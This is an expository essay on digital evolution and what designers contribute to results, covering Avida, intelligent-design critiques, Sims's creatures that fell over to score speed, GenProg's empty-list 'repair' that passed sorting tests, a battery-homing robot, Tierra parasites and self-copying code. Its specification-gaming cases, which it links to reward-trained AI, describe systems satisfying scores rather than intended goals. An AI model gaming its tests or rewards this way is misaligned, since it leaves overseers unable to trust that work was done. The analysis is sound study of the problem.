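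The critics trace this help to several design choices. In their simulations, removing the rewards for XOR and NOR cut the active information gained per executed instruction by more than a quarter, and removing four rewards cut it by about two-thirds or more. This makes it more likely that the drop from 46 to 34 per cent in the original experiment was real. The search also became less efficient when they replaced the ancestor's filler, a repeated nop-C instruction, with either of two similar instructions, apparently because nop-C is useful in building EQU. They ask anyone who publishes a simulation of evolution to report how difficult the problem is and how much prior knowledge went into the search. This request is reasonable, and evolutionists could accept it without accepting intelligent design.

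The critics also replaced the population with a single program that mutates repeatedly and discards every change that lowers its fitness. This "ratchet" gained about 13 times as much active information per instruction as Avida did. The critics conclude that the success is due to the rewards, which the evolutionary program merely exploits, and rather inefficiently. But the ratchet also works by random mutation and selection. It raises fitness faster, but it could never have taken the route in the case study, because it would have rejected the mutation at step 110 that halved fitness.

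### No free lunch

The critics also claim more broadly that any search that beats blind search owes its success to information already available to it. They call this conservation of information, and they draw on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In outline, the theorems show that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible ways of scoring candidates.

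An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. Each scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible score tables. Suppose a searcher tests A and it scores 0. Four tables remain, and B and C each score 1 in two of them, so the result for A gives her no reason to prefer either. Two tests find at least one 1 in six of the eight tables, whatever order she chooses.

If A and B resemble each other and always score the same, only four tables remain. Testing A and then B finds a 1 in two of them, while testing A and then C finds a 1 in three. One search method can therefore beat another if the scores have a pattern it exploits. Evolution exploits the tendency of similar genomes to have similar fitness.

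A natural landscape may have such a pattern even if nobody put it there. The critics reply with an argument they call the search for the search. They claim that finding an environment in which evolution succeeds is exponentially harder than finding the solution directly, so the environment itself needs explaining. Calculating the probability of finding such an environment requires a distribution over possible environments. The book's general rule for blind search is Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another.

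This uniform baseline is the weakest part of the argument. If every assignment of fitness to genomes is equally likely, a program's fitness carries no information about the fitness of a copy that differs by one instruction, so almost every mutation would change fitness to an unrelated value. In the Avida case study, however, 48 of the 111 steps left fitness unchanged, and most of the others changed it by no more than about 3 per cent. A surviving lineage exaggerates this smoothness, because the worst mutations leave no descendants, but the difference from the uniform baseline is still very large. *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Häggström, 2007) examines the assumptions behind Dembski's use of the theorems and concludes that his argument is irrelevant to evolutionary biology.

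Some critics of Dembski go further and argue that even the uniform baseline isn't so bad for evolution. Erik Tellgren, whose analysis PvM (2006) presents in *Intelligent Design Explained*, accepts that the theorem's assumptions lead to rugged landscapes, where fitness varies sharply between neighbours, but argues that evolution does not do prohibitively badly on them. Thomas English calls the uniform distribution "benign". The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes his calculation that 916 random samples are almost certain to include one better than 99 per cent of all candidates.

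English's result is correct but does little to help with EQU. If only one program in a trillion performs the function, a program in the top 1 per cent will still almost certainly not perform it. The critics estimate that a blind search would need to test about 700 billion programs to have an even chance of finding one that does.

At least one design proponent has conceded part of the point about smoothness. In an exchange reported in *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), he accepts that a fitness landscape somewhat smoother than expected by chance would supply some active information. He doubts it would supply enough to account for biology, but admits he has no proof. The disagreement is then about how smooth real fitness landscapes are, an empirical question that no theorem about averages can settle.

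Avida's designers still contributed to the result, because they chose the rewards and the instructions deliberately. The evidence for their contribution comes from removing the rewards for simpler functions and counting the runs in which the complex function failed to appear. That evidence does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorems.

### Whether a necessary ladder is a supplied solution

Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler functions that were also useful. They replied, "that is precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and noted that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded. Marks, Dembski and Ewert accept this result and agree that the deck is stacked, but they infer that if evolution requires a stacked deck, it requires a designer.

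The researchers' reply defends the experiment well as a test. Darwin's hypothesis was that complex organs arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful, and nobody can test it in a world where simpler things have no use. Hoppe makes the same point in response to a 2014 article by Ewert, who objected that Avida's developers had chosen a feature that could evolve easily. Ewert also argued that the real question is whether living things have such useful intermediate steps, which is only an assumption in Avida. Hoppe answers that nature is full of gradients. But a gradient need not lead to any particular organ, so Ewert is right that only evidence from biology can settle the question.

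For an artificial system, what the designers contributed matters more. They wrote a test for EQU into the world and gave it the largest reward, so they foresaw and intended that programs might perform it. Performing EQU is therefore programmed in the sense that the designers specified the result they would reward. The critics compare Avida to a pinball machine, in which the ball takes a different path every time but nearly always ends up in the same hole. The comparison is fair for the function, except that 27 of the 50 populations with all rewards never evolved EQU.

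It describes the programs poorly. The reward depends only on a program's output, and the critics themselves estimate that about 1.8 × 10¹⁰⁸ sequences of 85 instructions would produce the right one. The reward table doesn't favour any of these over another of the same length and speed, and the populations ended up with different ones. The active information of about 15 bits measures how much more likely evolution was than blind search to find some program that performs EQU, not how much of any particular program the designers wrote. In the case study, they wrote 8 of the 35 essential instructions, all of which the program inherited from the ancestor.

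So the fact that EQU needed the rewards doesn't show that the programmers supplied the solution. The searcher in the row of boxes needs the ticking to find the watch, but the watch would tick even if it had fallen into its box by accident and the watchmaker didn't know which box it was in. Avida's designers knew more than the watchmaker, because they knew that simple logic functions can serve as parts of harder ones. That knowledge was a substantial help, but it falls well short of an EQU program. The designers also had a 19-instruction EQU program, but they did not put it in the ancestor.

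Even the claim that EQU needed the simpler rewards holds only for the instruction set the researchers chose. The critics built *Minivida*, a simplified version of Avida that runs in a web browser, and removed the instructions they considered useless for EQU. In one run with all rewards, EQU appeared within 11 generations. It also appeared when only EQU was rewarded, although it had never evolved under that condition in 50 Avida runs. Whether EQU needs the simpler rewards therefore depends partly on the instruction set, and crediting the reward table alone would be as arbitrary as the accounting for the pellet robot's regrowth.

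Marks, Dembski and Ewert suspect that the useless instructions made EQU evolve slowly enough to look impressive, although they do not accuse the researchers of deceit. At least some of these instructions have a more innocent explanation. Avida programs need the copying instructions to reproduce, but Minivida ignores most of what those instructions do, so there they only get in the way. A fairer comparison would keep the copying instructions, remove the other useless ones, and run Avida with and without the simpler rewards.

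## Creatures that fell over and a robot that recharged: what a fitness function implies

Avida's reward table listed the logic functions that its programs later performed. Many fitness functions are less direct. A designer who wants a creature to walk may reward speed, because speed is easy to measure and she expects only walkers to be fast. Which creatures score well then depends on everything else in the system that can make a creature fast.

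### Walking scored as speed

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims presented creatures that had evolved in a simulated physical world. Their bodies are rigid blocks connected by joints. Their controllers are networks of simple units. Some units sense joint angles, contact or the direction of a light, while others add, compare, store values or oscillate. The network's outputs act as muscle forces at the joints. Each genome describes both the body and the controller, so the two evolve together. Populations typically contained 300 creatures. In each generation the best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other places.

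According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for creatures that would push themselves along with limbs or slither like snakes. He scored each one by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some also turned somersaults, which carried them further.

To see why falling can score well, suppose a uniform pole 3 metres tall topples without its foot slipping. Its centre of mass starts 1.5 metres above the foot and ends on the ground 1.5 metres to one side, so its average horizontal velocity over ten seconds is 0.15 metres per second. A creature that shuffles along at a steady 0.1 metres per second covers only 1 metre in that time. The pole scores higher even though it lies still for most of the ten seconds, and a 6-metre pole would double its score. Falling also needs no coordination, whereas even a poor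 walker needs several parts that move in time with each other.

Sims kept the speed score but began scoring only after the simulation had run without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. The pole would then start the scored period flat on the ground and score nothing, while the shuffler would still cover its metre. The change in effect removed the energy stored in an upright body. Lehman and colleagues give no counts of runs with and without the change, so the size of its effect is unknown, but given the mechanics, it almost certainly made falling less likely to evolve.

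After the change, separate runs produced very different ways of moving. Some creatures walked on the corners of their blocks with a lizard-like gait, and some rocked forward by wagging a limb in the air. Others pulled themselves along like inchworms, and a few hopped. Sims used the same score for all of them, so the score explains why the creatures were fast but not why one hopped and another crawled. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes several researchers who replicated such results on ordinary PCs, so the results do not depend on Sims's own program.

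He wrote more of his expectations into the score for swimming. It used the greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles scored poorly, and it gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so a single push at the start was not enough. These rules excluded unwanted ways of scoring well without describing how to swim.

Some of Sims's swimmers were fast because of errors in the simulated physics. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates each part's velocity and acceleration at the start of a short time step and treats both as constant until the step ends. This can add energy that a real system would not gain. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (2π*h*/*T*)², where *h* is the length of the step and *T* is the time of one full oscillation. If an oscillation takes 100 steps, the weight gains about 48 per cent in energy per oscillation.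 If it takes only ten, the energy grows about 28-fold. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from errors of this kind and used it to swim quickly. The score measured what Sims wanted and the fault was in the environment, so he corrected the physics.

### A corrected score that failed again

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

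Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower scores nothing under this rule. But some very tall creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times as high as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot upward. If the pole were 70 centimetres long, turning it upside down would lift the foot by about 70 centimetres without any jump.

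Sims had scored jumping slightly differently, by the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If the program recalculates at each moment which part is lowest, the upside-down pole scores almost nothing, because its head is then its lowest part and close to the ground. Krcah's program selected the block once and kept tracking it. Few readers comparing the two rules in advance would have noticed that this difference mattered.

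Lehman and colleagues connect such cases with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once there is pressure to raise it. Among creatures that walk, speed is a fair guide to how well they walk. But selection keeps the highest scorers from everything that the encoding and mutations have produced, including bodies whose speed has nothing to do with walking. Stronger selection is likely to find more of these bodies.

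The same thing happens with tests that people wrote for other people. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, on a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their model of the forces, but the next result violated a different physical law. They then gave up the collaboration.

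Adding terms to the score helps only if the designer weights them correctly. *Emergent Morphology* describes animated walkers that gained points for locomotion and for holding their heads high, and lost points for moving the head or hitting the ground with it. Locomotion improved in every population, but in some the walkers swung their heads wildly to shift their balance, or used them as feet. The program adds the terms together, so a penalty does not rule out a behaviour, though the designer may have meant it to. If using the head as a foot gains 5 points for speed and loses 3 for collisions, selection will keep it, but if it loses 6, selection will not.

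In a 1999 essay on Sims's creatures, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles argued that a designer's intentions are only implicit in the fitness criteria and become explicit when he steps in to prevent a result he dislikes. In one of her examples, pairs of creatures competed for a cube. A tall creature could win by falling onto it, so Sims made taller creatures start further away.

Her point affects any estimate of how much a designer put into a system. Lehman and colleagues complain that scientific papers normally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Someone who reads only the final score sees a rule about letting bodies settle, and may not realise that Sims added it after watching earlier creatures fall over. He was in effect selecting among versions of the score while the program selected among creatures. But he mostly learned which behaviours to rule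 out, and his corrections contain no instructions for hopping.

### A robot that returned to its charger

An indirect score can also produce a behaviour the designers hoped for. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) evolved controllers for a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across and tested every candidate on the robot itself. They wanted to know whether it would learn to recharge its battery if recharging was not part of the score.

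The robot moved about a 40 by 45 centimetre arena. A tower of small lamps in one corner gave the only light in the room, and the floor beneath it was painted black out to a radius of about 8 centimetres. The robot's battery recharged fully and instantly whenever it was over the black floor. A full battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. A robot's life ended when its battery ran out, or after 150 steps if it hadn't run out by then. The experimenters simulated the battery in software because they estimated that the real one's long running and charging times would have stretched the ten-day experiment to about six years.

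At each step away from the black floor, the robot earned

*V*(1 − *i*),

where *V* is the average speed of its two wheels and *i* is the reading of its most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot therefore scored well by turning its wheels fast while keeping away from walls. In an earlier experiment, in a corridor, the score had contained a third factor that rewarded driving straight. Without that factor, as the experimenters pointed out, a robot could do reasonably well by spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena.

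After 240 generations, the best robot's behaviour was much more elaborate. It crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs, turned sharply at the walls and returned to the black floor when its battery had about a tenth of its charge left. It stayed there only long enough to turn round, then drove off again.

### Why recharging paid

The program added up the points over the robot's whole life and divided the total by 150, the greatest possible number of steps. The table compares three imaginary robots, using invented values for the points they earn at each step:

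| Robot | Steps lived | Points per step off the black floor | Steps on the black floor | Total divided by 150 | Total divided by steps lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spins in the middle | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Drives about and recharges | 150 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Stays on the black floor | 150 | none | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that recharges scores less per step than the spinning one but keeps scoring for three times as long. Because the program divided the total score by 150, a spinner that lasted 50 steps could score no more than 0.33, even with a perfect 1 at every step. If the program had divided by the number of steps the robot lived, which sounds just as natural, the spinner would easily have scored higher. So the incentive to recharge came partly from dividing by 150.

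The formula for each step also mattered, because it made leaving the charger worthwhile. Floreano and Mondada suggest repeating the experiment without a fitness function and letting the robots that live longest reproduce. In the same arena, a robot that parked on the black floor would then do as well as one that drove about, since both would last 150 steps. Robots might still find the charger, but selection would no longer favour leaving it.

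### What the arena and the sensors supplied

The black floor recharged the battery, and a light sensor under the robot detected when the robot was on it. The lamps indicated the direction of the charger from a distance, and another input gave the controller the remaining charge. The designers provided all of these, and the score includes none of them.

To find out what the finished robot relied on, they switched off the lamps. It still crossed the arena and turned at the walls, though on more curved paths. It did not reach the charger, and spent its last 18 steps driving in circles in the middle. They also started it from four places equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the black floor, and with at most six steps of charge left it drove straight to it. The evolved controller clearly used both the light and the battery reading.

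A finished robot may use something that its evolution did not require. The designers did not repeat the evolution in the dark, so it is unclear whether a population without lamps would have failed or found another way home, such as following the wall to the corner. Comparing the arena with the earlier corridor does not help much, because the battery, the lamps, the floor, some of the sensors, the controller's structure and the score all changed together.

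They did change one thing by itself when they put small obstacles in the arena. When the obstacles were there from the beginning, the robots did not learn to return regularly to the charger. When the obstacles were added after homing had evolved, even the best robots reached the charger from only a few starting positions, although the experiment ran for almost 1,000 hours. In the original arena, homing evolved again from different starting weights in 150 generations. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on an open floor, which would have been hard to guess from the fitness formula.

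The earlier corridor experiment contains a smaller example of the same thing. The formula gave the same score for driving in either direction, but the robot had six proximity sensors on one side and two on the other, and the populations soon came to drive with the six in front. Robots that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners they could not detect. The preference therefore came from the sensors and the walls rather than the formula.

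Floreano and Mondada claim more boldly that the robot itself created the sub-goals of driving straight, finding the charger and returning in time, and that it built an internal map of the arena. The evidence for something like a map is fairly good. The controller had five internal units, with connections that carried their activity from one step to the next. One unit's activity varied systematically with the robot's position and heading, and in normal driving it rose steadily once the battery ran low. When the experimenters cut all the connections that carried activity forward, the robot could not even navigate properly, but this does not isolate that one unit's contribution.

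Nobody wrote this map; the designers chose the number of units and how they were connected, and evolution set the connection strengths. But it is too strong to say that the goal of recharging was "created by the robot". The designers had built a world in which robots that recharged could score more than robots that did not, and they ran the experiment to see whether recharging would evolve.

### The same relation to the score

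Nobody wrote instructions for falling over or recharging, and neither Sims's score nor the robot's describes the behaviour that evolved. In each case, someone who knew how the behaviour was scored and what the environment was like could explain afterwards why it did well, as the pole and the three imaginary robots illustrate.

The two results differ in what the designers expected and wanted. Sims expected limbs but got poles that fell over, which he had neither foreseen nor intended. Floreano and Mondada had considered in advance that the robot might learn to recharge, and they were pleased when it did. Calling the first result a cheat and the second a discovery reflects what the designers wanted rather than any difference in how evolution produced them.

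Researchers who train AI systems by reward meet the same mismatch between what they measure and what they want.

### Two scales for the designer's share

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) ranks scores by how much prior knowledge of the solution they include, which helps show how much of a behaviour a given score already contains. Scores based on training data include the most, because they specify the correct output for each input. Scores that reward particular reactions to what the robot senses include less. Aggregate scores include the least, because they measure only how well the robot had done by the end of the test.

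Sims's average velocity is an aggregate score. The robot's *V*(1 − *i*) is closer to the middle of the ranking because it rewards fast wheels and distance from walls at every step. By this standard, Sims put in less knowledge than Floreano and Mondada did, which seems right for moving about. But *V*(1 − *i*) contains a good deal of knowledge about avoiding walls and none about recharging, so no single position in the ranking fits both behaviours. The ranking also covers only the score, and the robot's designers put most of their knowledge about recharging into the lamps, the painted floor, the battery sensor and the length of a life.

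Even someone who wants evolution to do the work may need to supply some prior knowledge. When Avida rewarded only EQU, EQU never evolved. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection in evolutionary robotics, distinguishes changes that redefine what counts as a good solution from changes that only help the search. Letting Sims's creatures settle before scoring them redefined a good solution. Avida's rewards for simpler functions helped the search, if EQU is the only goal. Both kinds of change add to what the designer contributes, but only redefining a good solution changes which behaviour ultimately scores best.

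The computer scientist John Koza, a pioneer of evolving computer programs, instead proposed dividing what the automated method delivers by the intelligence people supply when they apply it to a particular problem. Unlike the ranking, this ratio accounts for the environment and the encoding as well as the score.

Koza's ratio is hard to calculate because neither what a method delivers nor the human input has a unit. The homing robot's ratio seems very high if only the short formula counts as human input, but much lower if the arena, the sensors and the division by 150 count too. For Sims's creatures, the input should probably include the corrections he made along the way. Active information does have a unit, but it does not measure human effort. Koza's ratio works best for comparing methods that receive the same help with the same problem, because the one that delivers more has the higher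 ratio and the help does not need to be measured.

### What a collection of anecdotes can establish

Most of what people know about the falling and somersaulting creatures comes from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" selection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. This is valuable because many of the incidents had never been reported in a scientific paper.

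Lehman and colleagues conclude from their collection that surprise is common in digital evolution. The collection cannot support that conclusion, because researchers with nothing odd to report had no reason to reply. If 1,000 researchers had each run 100 experiments, and only one experiment in 1,000 had surprised anybody, there would still have been 100 stories to send in. Krcah's motionless towers appeared only "occasionally", but most of the anecdotes do not include the number of runs that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, which would be much better evidence if it also counted the uneventful runs.

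Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, which is fair to Sims. Halving the height of a pole is easy, but he would first have had to think of the pole. Memory can also exaggerate surprise, and a story that researchers have told at conferences for twenty years may have become more astonishing than the event was. Lehman and colleagues also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although they still get comical results from new simulations.

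None of this matters much for the collection's more modest claim, that good digital models of evolution "do not blindly reflect the desires and biases of their creators". A few well-documented cases are enough to show that such results happen, however the editors chose them. Sims, for example, did not want creatures that fell over. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved the fastest gaits they could find for a simulated six-legged robot, one for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

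The collection lists the elbow-walking under results that exceeded expectations and the falling creatures under misspecified fitness functions. Both did what their scores rewarded, in ways the experimenters had not imagined. The researchers who wanted a wide variety of gaits were glad to have one more, whereas Sims wanted creatures that walked. The collection classifies results by whether the experimenters wanted them, which suits a guide for people who want to avoid trouble, but not by how much the design contributed.

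The claim is therefore right about desires but doubtful about biases, because "bias" can mean two things. One is an opinion the designer holds, such as the belief that creatures travel on limbs, and the falling creatures did not reflect that. Vié and colleagues, when they warn about objective functions, use the word for a tilt that the designer's choices give to the search. The falling creatures reflected this second kind of bias very closely. The score measured speed from a moment when the creature was still upright, so it favoured tall bodies, whether or not Sims had noticed.

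## Tierra and later systems without a fitness function

Sims and the designers of the homing robot each wrote a fitness function and then found out what it favoured. Some researchers believe that evolution would achieve more without one. Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray put this idea into practice in Tierra, Avida's forerunner, whose self-copying programs compete under implicit selection.

### Copying in a crowded memory

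*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra as a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", has room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single hand-written, 80-instruction program called the ancestor. Each program, or creature, has its own simulated processor, and the system runs each processor briefly in turn.

The ancestor first finds where it begins and ends, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of memory of that size. It then calls its copying procedure, which copies the ancestor into the new block one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction turns the copy into a separate creature with its own processor. The parent then starts another copy, which takes 813 steps.

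Tierran programs find places in memory by matching templates, an idea Ray took from the way protein molecules fit together. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve only as marks, 0 and 1. A jump followed by the marks 0011 sends the processor to the nearest place with the opposite pattern, 1100. The ancestor has 1111 at its beginning, 1110 at its end and 1100 at the start of its copying procedure. A search can extend a few hundred instructions through memory, beyond the program's own code.

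Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flips other bits at random throughout the soup, and sometimes executes an instruction slightly wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting creatures from the top of a queue. Newborn creatures join at the bottom, so the oldest generally die first, but a creature that makes errors moves up the queue and dies sooner.

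### How one flipped bit made a parasite

The mark for the copying procedure, 1100, differs from the mark for the end of the creature, 1110, by one bit. If a mutation flips that bit, the creature identifies the start of its copying procedure as its own end and calculates its length as 45 instead of 80. Its offspring then contain only the first 45 instructions, which include the call to the copying procedure but not the procedure itself.

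Such a creature cannot reproduce alone. If an ancestor lies nearby, the call finds the 1100 mark in the ancestor's code. Tierra prevents creatures from writing in one another's memory but allows them to read and execute the code there, so the short creature's processor runs the ancestor's copying procedure. Because the processor still holds the short creature's own location and length, the procedure copies the short creature. Control then returns to this parasite, which divides. Its host loses no processor time but now has another competitor.

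Short creatures have an advantage because copying takes up most of a creature's time. At about ten steps per instruction, the parasite needs roughly 460 steps for a copy, so it can make almost nine copies while the ancestor makes five. This assumes that every creature gets equally long turns on its processor. Ray could also make turns proportional to length, which would give the parasite 45/80 of the ancestor's time for 45/80 of the work. Ray's choice of setting therefore determined how much a creature gained by being short.

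The parasites could not displace their hosts, because their calls failed when no host was in range. When Ray put only ancestors and 45-instruction parasites in the soup, the numbers of both rose and fell in a stable cycle.

### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheats

In longer runs, creatures of 79 instructions often dominated, and parasites kept appearing among them without spreading. Ray tested one of these creatures by placing a parasite between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. Some parasites later evolved ways to overcome this immunity.

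Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites and drove them to extinction. The ancestor's copying procedure ends by returning control to whichever creature called it. A hyper-parasite's procedure instead jumps to the code that measures the hyper-parasite's own location and length. When a parasite's processor runs this procedure, those values replace the parasite's, and from then on the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

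They left behind populations of close relatives, in which creatures evolved that could reproduce only in groups. Cheats then invaded the groups and exploited the cooperation.

### The case for withdrawing the score

In most simulations of evolution, the simulator decides which candidates survive and copies them itself. Ray objected that organisms in such a simulation are not free to "invent their own fitness functions". In Tierra, an organism's success depends on which other organisms are present. For example, the ability to resist or subvert parasites is useful only while there are parasites. To reward these abilities with a score, a designer would have had to think of parasites in advance.

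Channon's (1996) master's thesis, *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, reached the same recommendation from a different starting point. He argued that people do not understand intelligence well enough to program it, so they should try to build a system that outperforms the specification they give it. A fitness function is a guess at what the best organism would be like, and Channon thought natural evolution could produce new abilities because it involves no such guess. He argued that doing without a fitness function would serve the purpose very well, but did not claim to have proved that it had to be removed.

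His example is a simulated world that Sannier and Goodman described in 1987. Its creatures needed food, which grew in two "farms" with opposite seasons. A farm yielded less if creatures had eaten too much or too little there in the previous period. Two kinds of creature evolved. "Farmers" stayed in one place, while "nomads" circled the world and passed through each farm in its summer. Farmers could survive without nomads, but nomads died out without farmers to keep the farms productive between visits.

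Channon rightly stresses that nobody specified the two classes, but somebody did specify two farms with opposite seasons in a world that creatures could walk around. Such a world gives an advantage to creatures that circle, much as the regrowing pellets gave an advantage to those that stepped back and forth.

Channon and Damper's *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* gives further evidence that good scores can be hard to write. It cites researchers who tried and failed to evolve schooling in simulated fish, and who concluded that writing a score for schooling can be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand.

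Channon and Damper also argue that artificial selection can select only for what its designer specified, so anything else that emerges must come from the system's own dynamics, which they call natural selection. But Sims's score for speed favoured falling over, which he had not specified. Channon and Damper could rightly reply that the falling came from the simulated physics, but then new behaviour can arise from a system's dynamics while a score is in use. Their argument is therefore no reason to remove the score, though the difficulty of writing one for schooling might be.

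### What Ray still chose

In *Tierra*, Ray describes the ability to replicate as the only clearly defined fitness criterion he imposed. He told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he predefined nothing else except "the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That exception is large, because Ray also designed the physics and chemistry.

Ray designed Tierra's instruction set so that programs could survive mutation. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program. One reason is that instructions contain numbers, such as memory addresses, and few of the possible numbers make sense. The language of Core Wars, a game in which programs attack each other, has ten instructions, but Ray calculates that it has about 10¹¹ if the same instruction with different numbers counts as a different instruction. Tierra has 32 instructions, none of which contain numbers.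 Each instruction is five bits long, and five bits have exactly 32 settings, so flipping any bit gives another valid instruction.

The templates mattered even more for the parasites. Channon and Damper show on paper that two bit flips are enough to reproduce Tierra's best-known results. The first produces the 45-instruction parasite. The second changes the template that the copying procedure uses for its exit, so that the creature measures itself again after every copy and becomes a hyper-parasite. They concede that evolution may have taken a slightly different route, and Ray's own hyper-parasite differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. But their exercise shows how close such creatures are to the ancestor Ray wrote.

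Ray's settings also allow an estimate of how long the first flip should take. The ancestor has 400 bits, and a soup full of ancestors makes about 1,200 copies per million steps. Copying errors and background mutations together should flip this particular bit somewhere in the soup about once every three to five million steps. He reports that parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps.

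The parasite was still unwritten, since no instruction in the simulator or the ancestor describes one. The case that it was unforeseeable is weaker. Someone who studied the ancestor's templates with parasites in mind could have predicted that the mutant would be 45 instructions long and would work, although this is much easier to see in hindsight. Predicting the rise and fall of the two populations probably requires a simulation, as Bedau's definition of emergence demands, but predicting that a parasite was possible does not.

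Channon and Damper call Tierra's removal rule a degree of artificial selection, because it deletes old programs and is biased against those that make errors. The designer also chooses how long each program's turn lasts. Neither setting specifies parasites, but both affect which programs leave descendants, as a fitness score does.

Ray wrote that Tierra's operating system and instruction set together determine which relationships between creatures are possible, including parasitism. He could have tested this by forbidding creatures to execute their neighbours' code and changing nothing else, which would rule out parasites of this kind. Avida is an approximate comparison, because by default its programs cannot read one another's instructions and such parasites cannot evolve. But Avida differs from Tierra in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an ablation would be.

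### Where the organism ends

Tim Taylor, who made the comparison with Avida, had built Cosmos, a relative of Tierra, for his doctoral thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999). In *Creativity in Evolution*, he argues that the freedom of evolving creatures depends on how much of each creature exists inside the world where they compete.

In a standard genetic algorithm, almost no part of an individual lies in an environment shared with others. The genomes are stored in a list and interact only with the fitness function. In Tierra, a creature's instructions lie in shared memory, where neighbours can read and execute them, but its processor and the rules for interpreting its instructions lie outside. Mutation can change the instructions but not the processor or the rule against writing in a neighbour's memory. The self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann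 designed for a grid of cells, somewhat like the Game of Life, is at the other extreme. It consists entirely of cells in the grid, and the same rules apply inside it and around it.

Taylor expects any part of an organism that lies outside the shared world to stay as the designer made it. Removing the fitness function does not change this. Tierra's parasites, for example, use their hosts only as a source of information. No creature in Tierra could evolve to eat another for its material, because Tierra has no material. A creature writes new instructions into free memory without having to collect them.

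Taylor distinguishes evolution that keeps producing new adaptations from evolution that finds new ways of sensing and acting, and calls only the second kind "creative". He thinks Tierra mostly produced the first kind. Channon and Damper agree that the range of what evolved in Tierra was narrow. Some of its creatures shrank to just over a quarter of the ancestor's length, but this took little more than deleting unnecessary instructions.

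Channon met the same limit in Geb, a world he built without a fitness function. Neural networks control its creatures, which can mate, kill, turn left, turn right or move forward. In every run that Channon and Damper report, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce. "Rebels" later had some success by turning to face these creatures and then holding that direction. Nobody specified either strategy, but Channon and Damper admit that the five built-in actions constrained what could evolve.

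Ray protected each creature's memory in Tierra because structures in earlier systems without such protection tended to destroy one another on contact. If creatures can change everything about one another, they may not last long enough to evolve.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Even in Tierra, the designer supplied a creature that could already reproduce. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, used neither a supplied ancestor nor a fitness score. Their main system, BFF, extends the minimal programming language Brainfuck. It starts with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Two copy a byte from one position to another, and the others move these positions, change bytes or form loops.

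In each round, the system pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it and cuts it in half again. A running program can overwrite any part of the joined string, including itself. If a program happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes onto its partner, two copies go back into the soup.

Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried the same idea with other instruction sets and environments. In some of these, a single long tape replaced the separate programs, and execution started at random places on it.

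| Instruction set | World | Did self-copying programs arise from random code? |
|---|---|---|
| BFF | Pairs of 64-byte programs | Yes, in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds |
| Forth, first version | Pairs of programs | Yes, in almost all runs within 1,000 rounds |
| Forth, first version adapted | One long tape | No |
| Forth, second version | One long tape | Yes, usually after about 180 billion instructions |
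| Z80, a real processor | 16-byte programs on a grid | Yes, in several successive generations |
| Intel 8080, a real processor | One long tape | Yes, two bytes repeated |
| SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction | Pairs of programs | No |
| RSUBLEQ4, a variant of SUBLEQ | Pairs of programs | No |

In all three worlds that failed to produce self-copying programs, a hand-written one spread once the experimenters put it in, so these worlds could at least sustain such programs.

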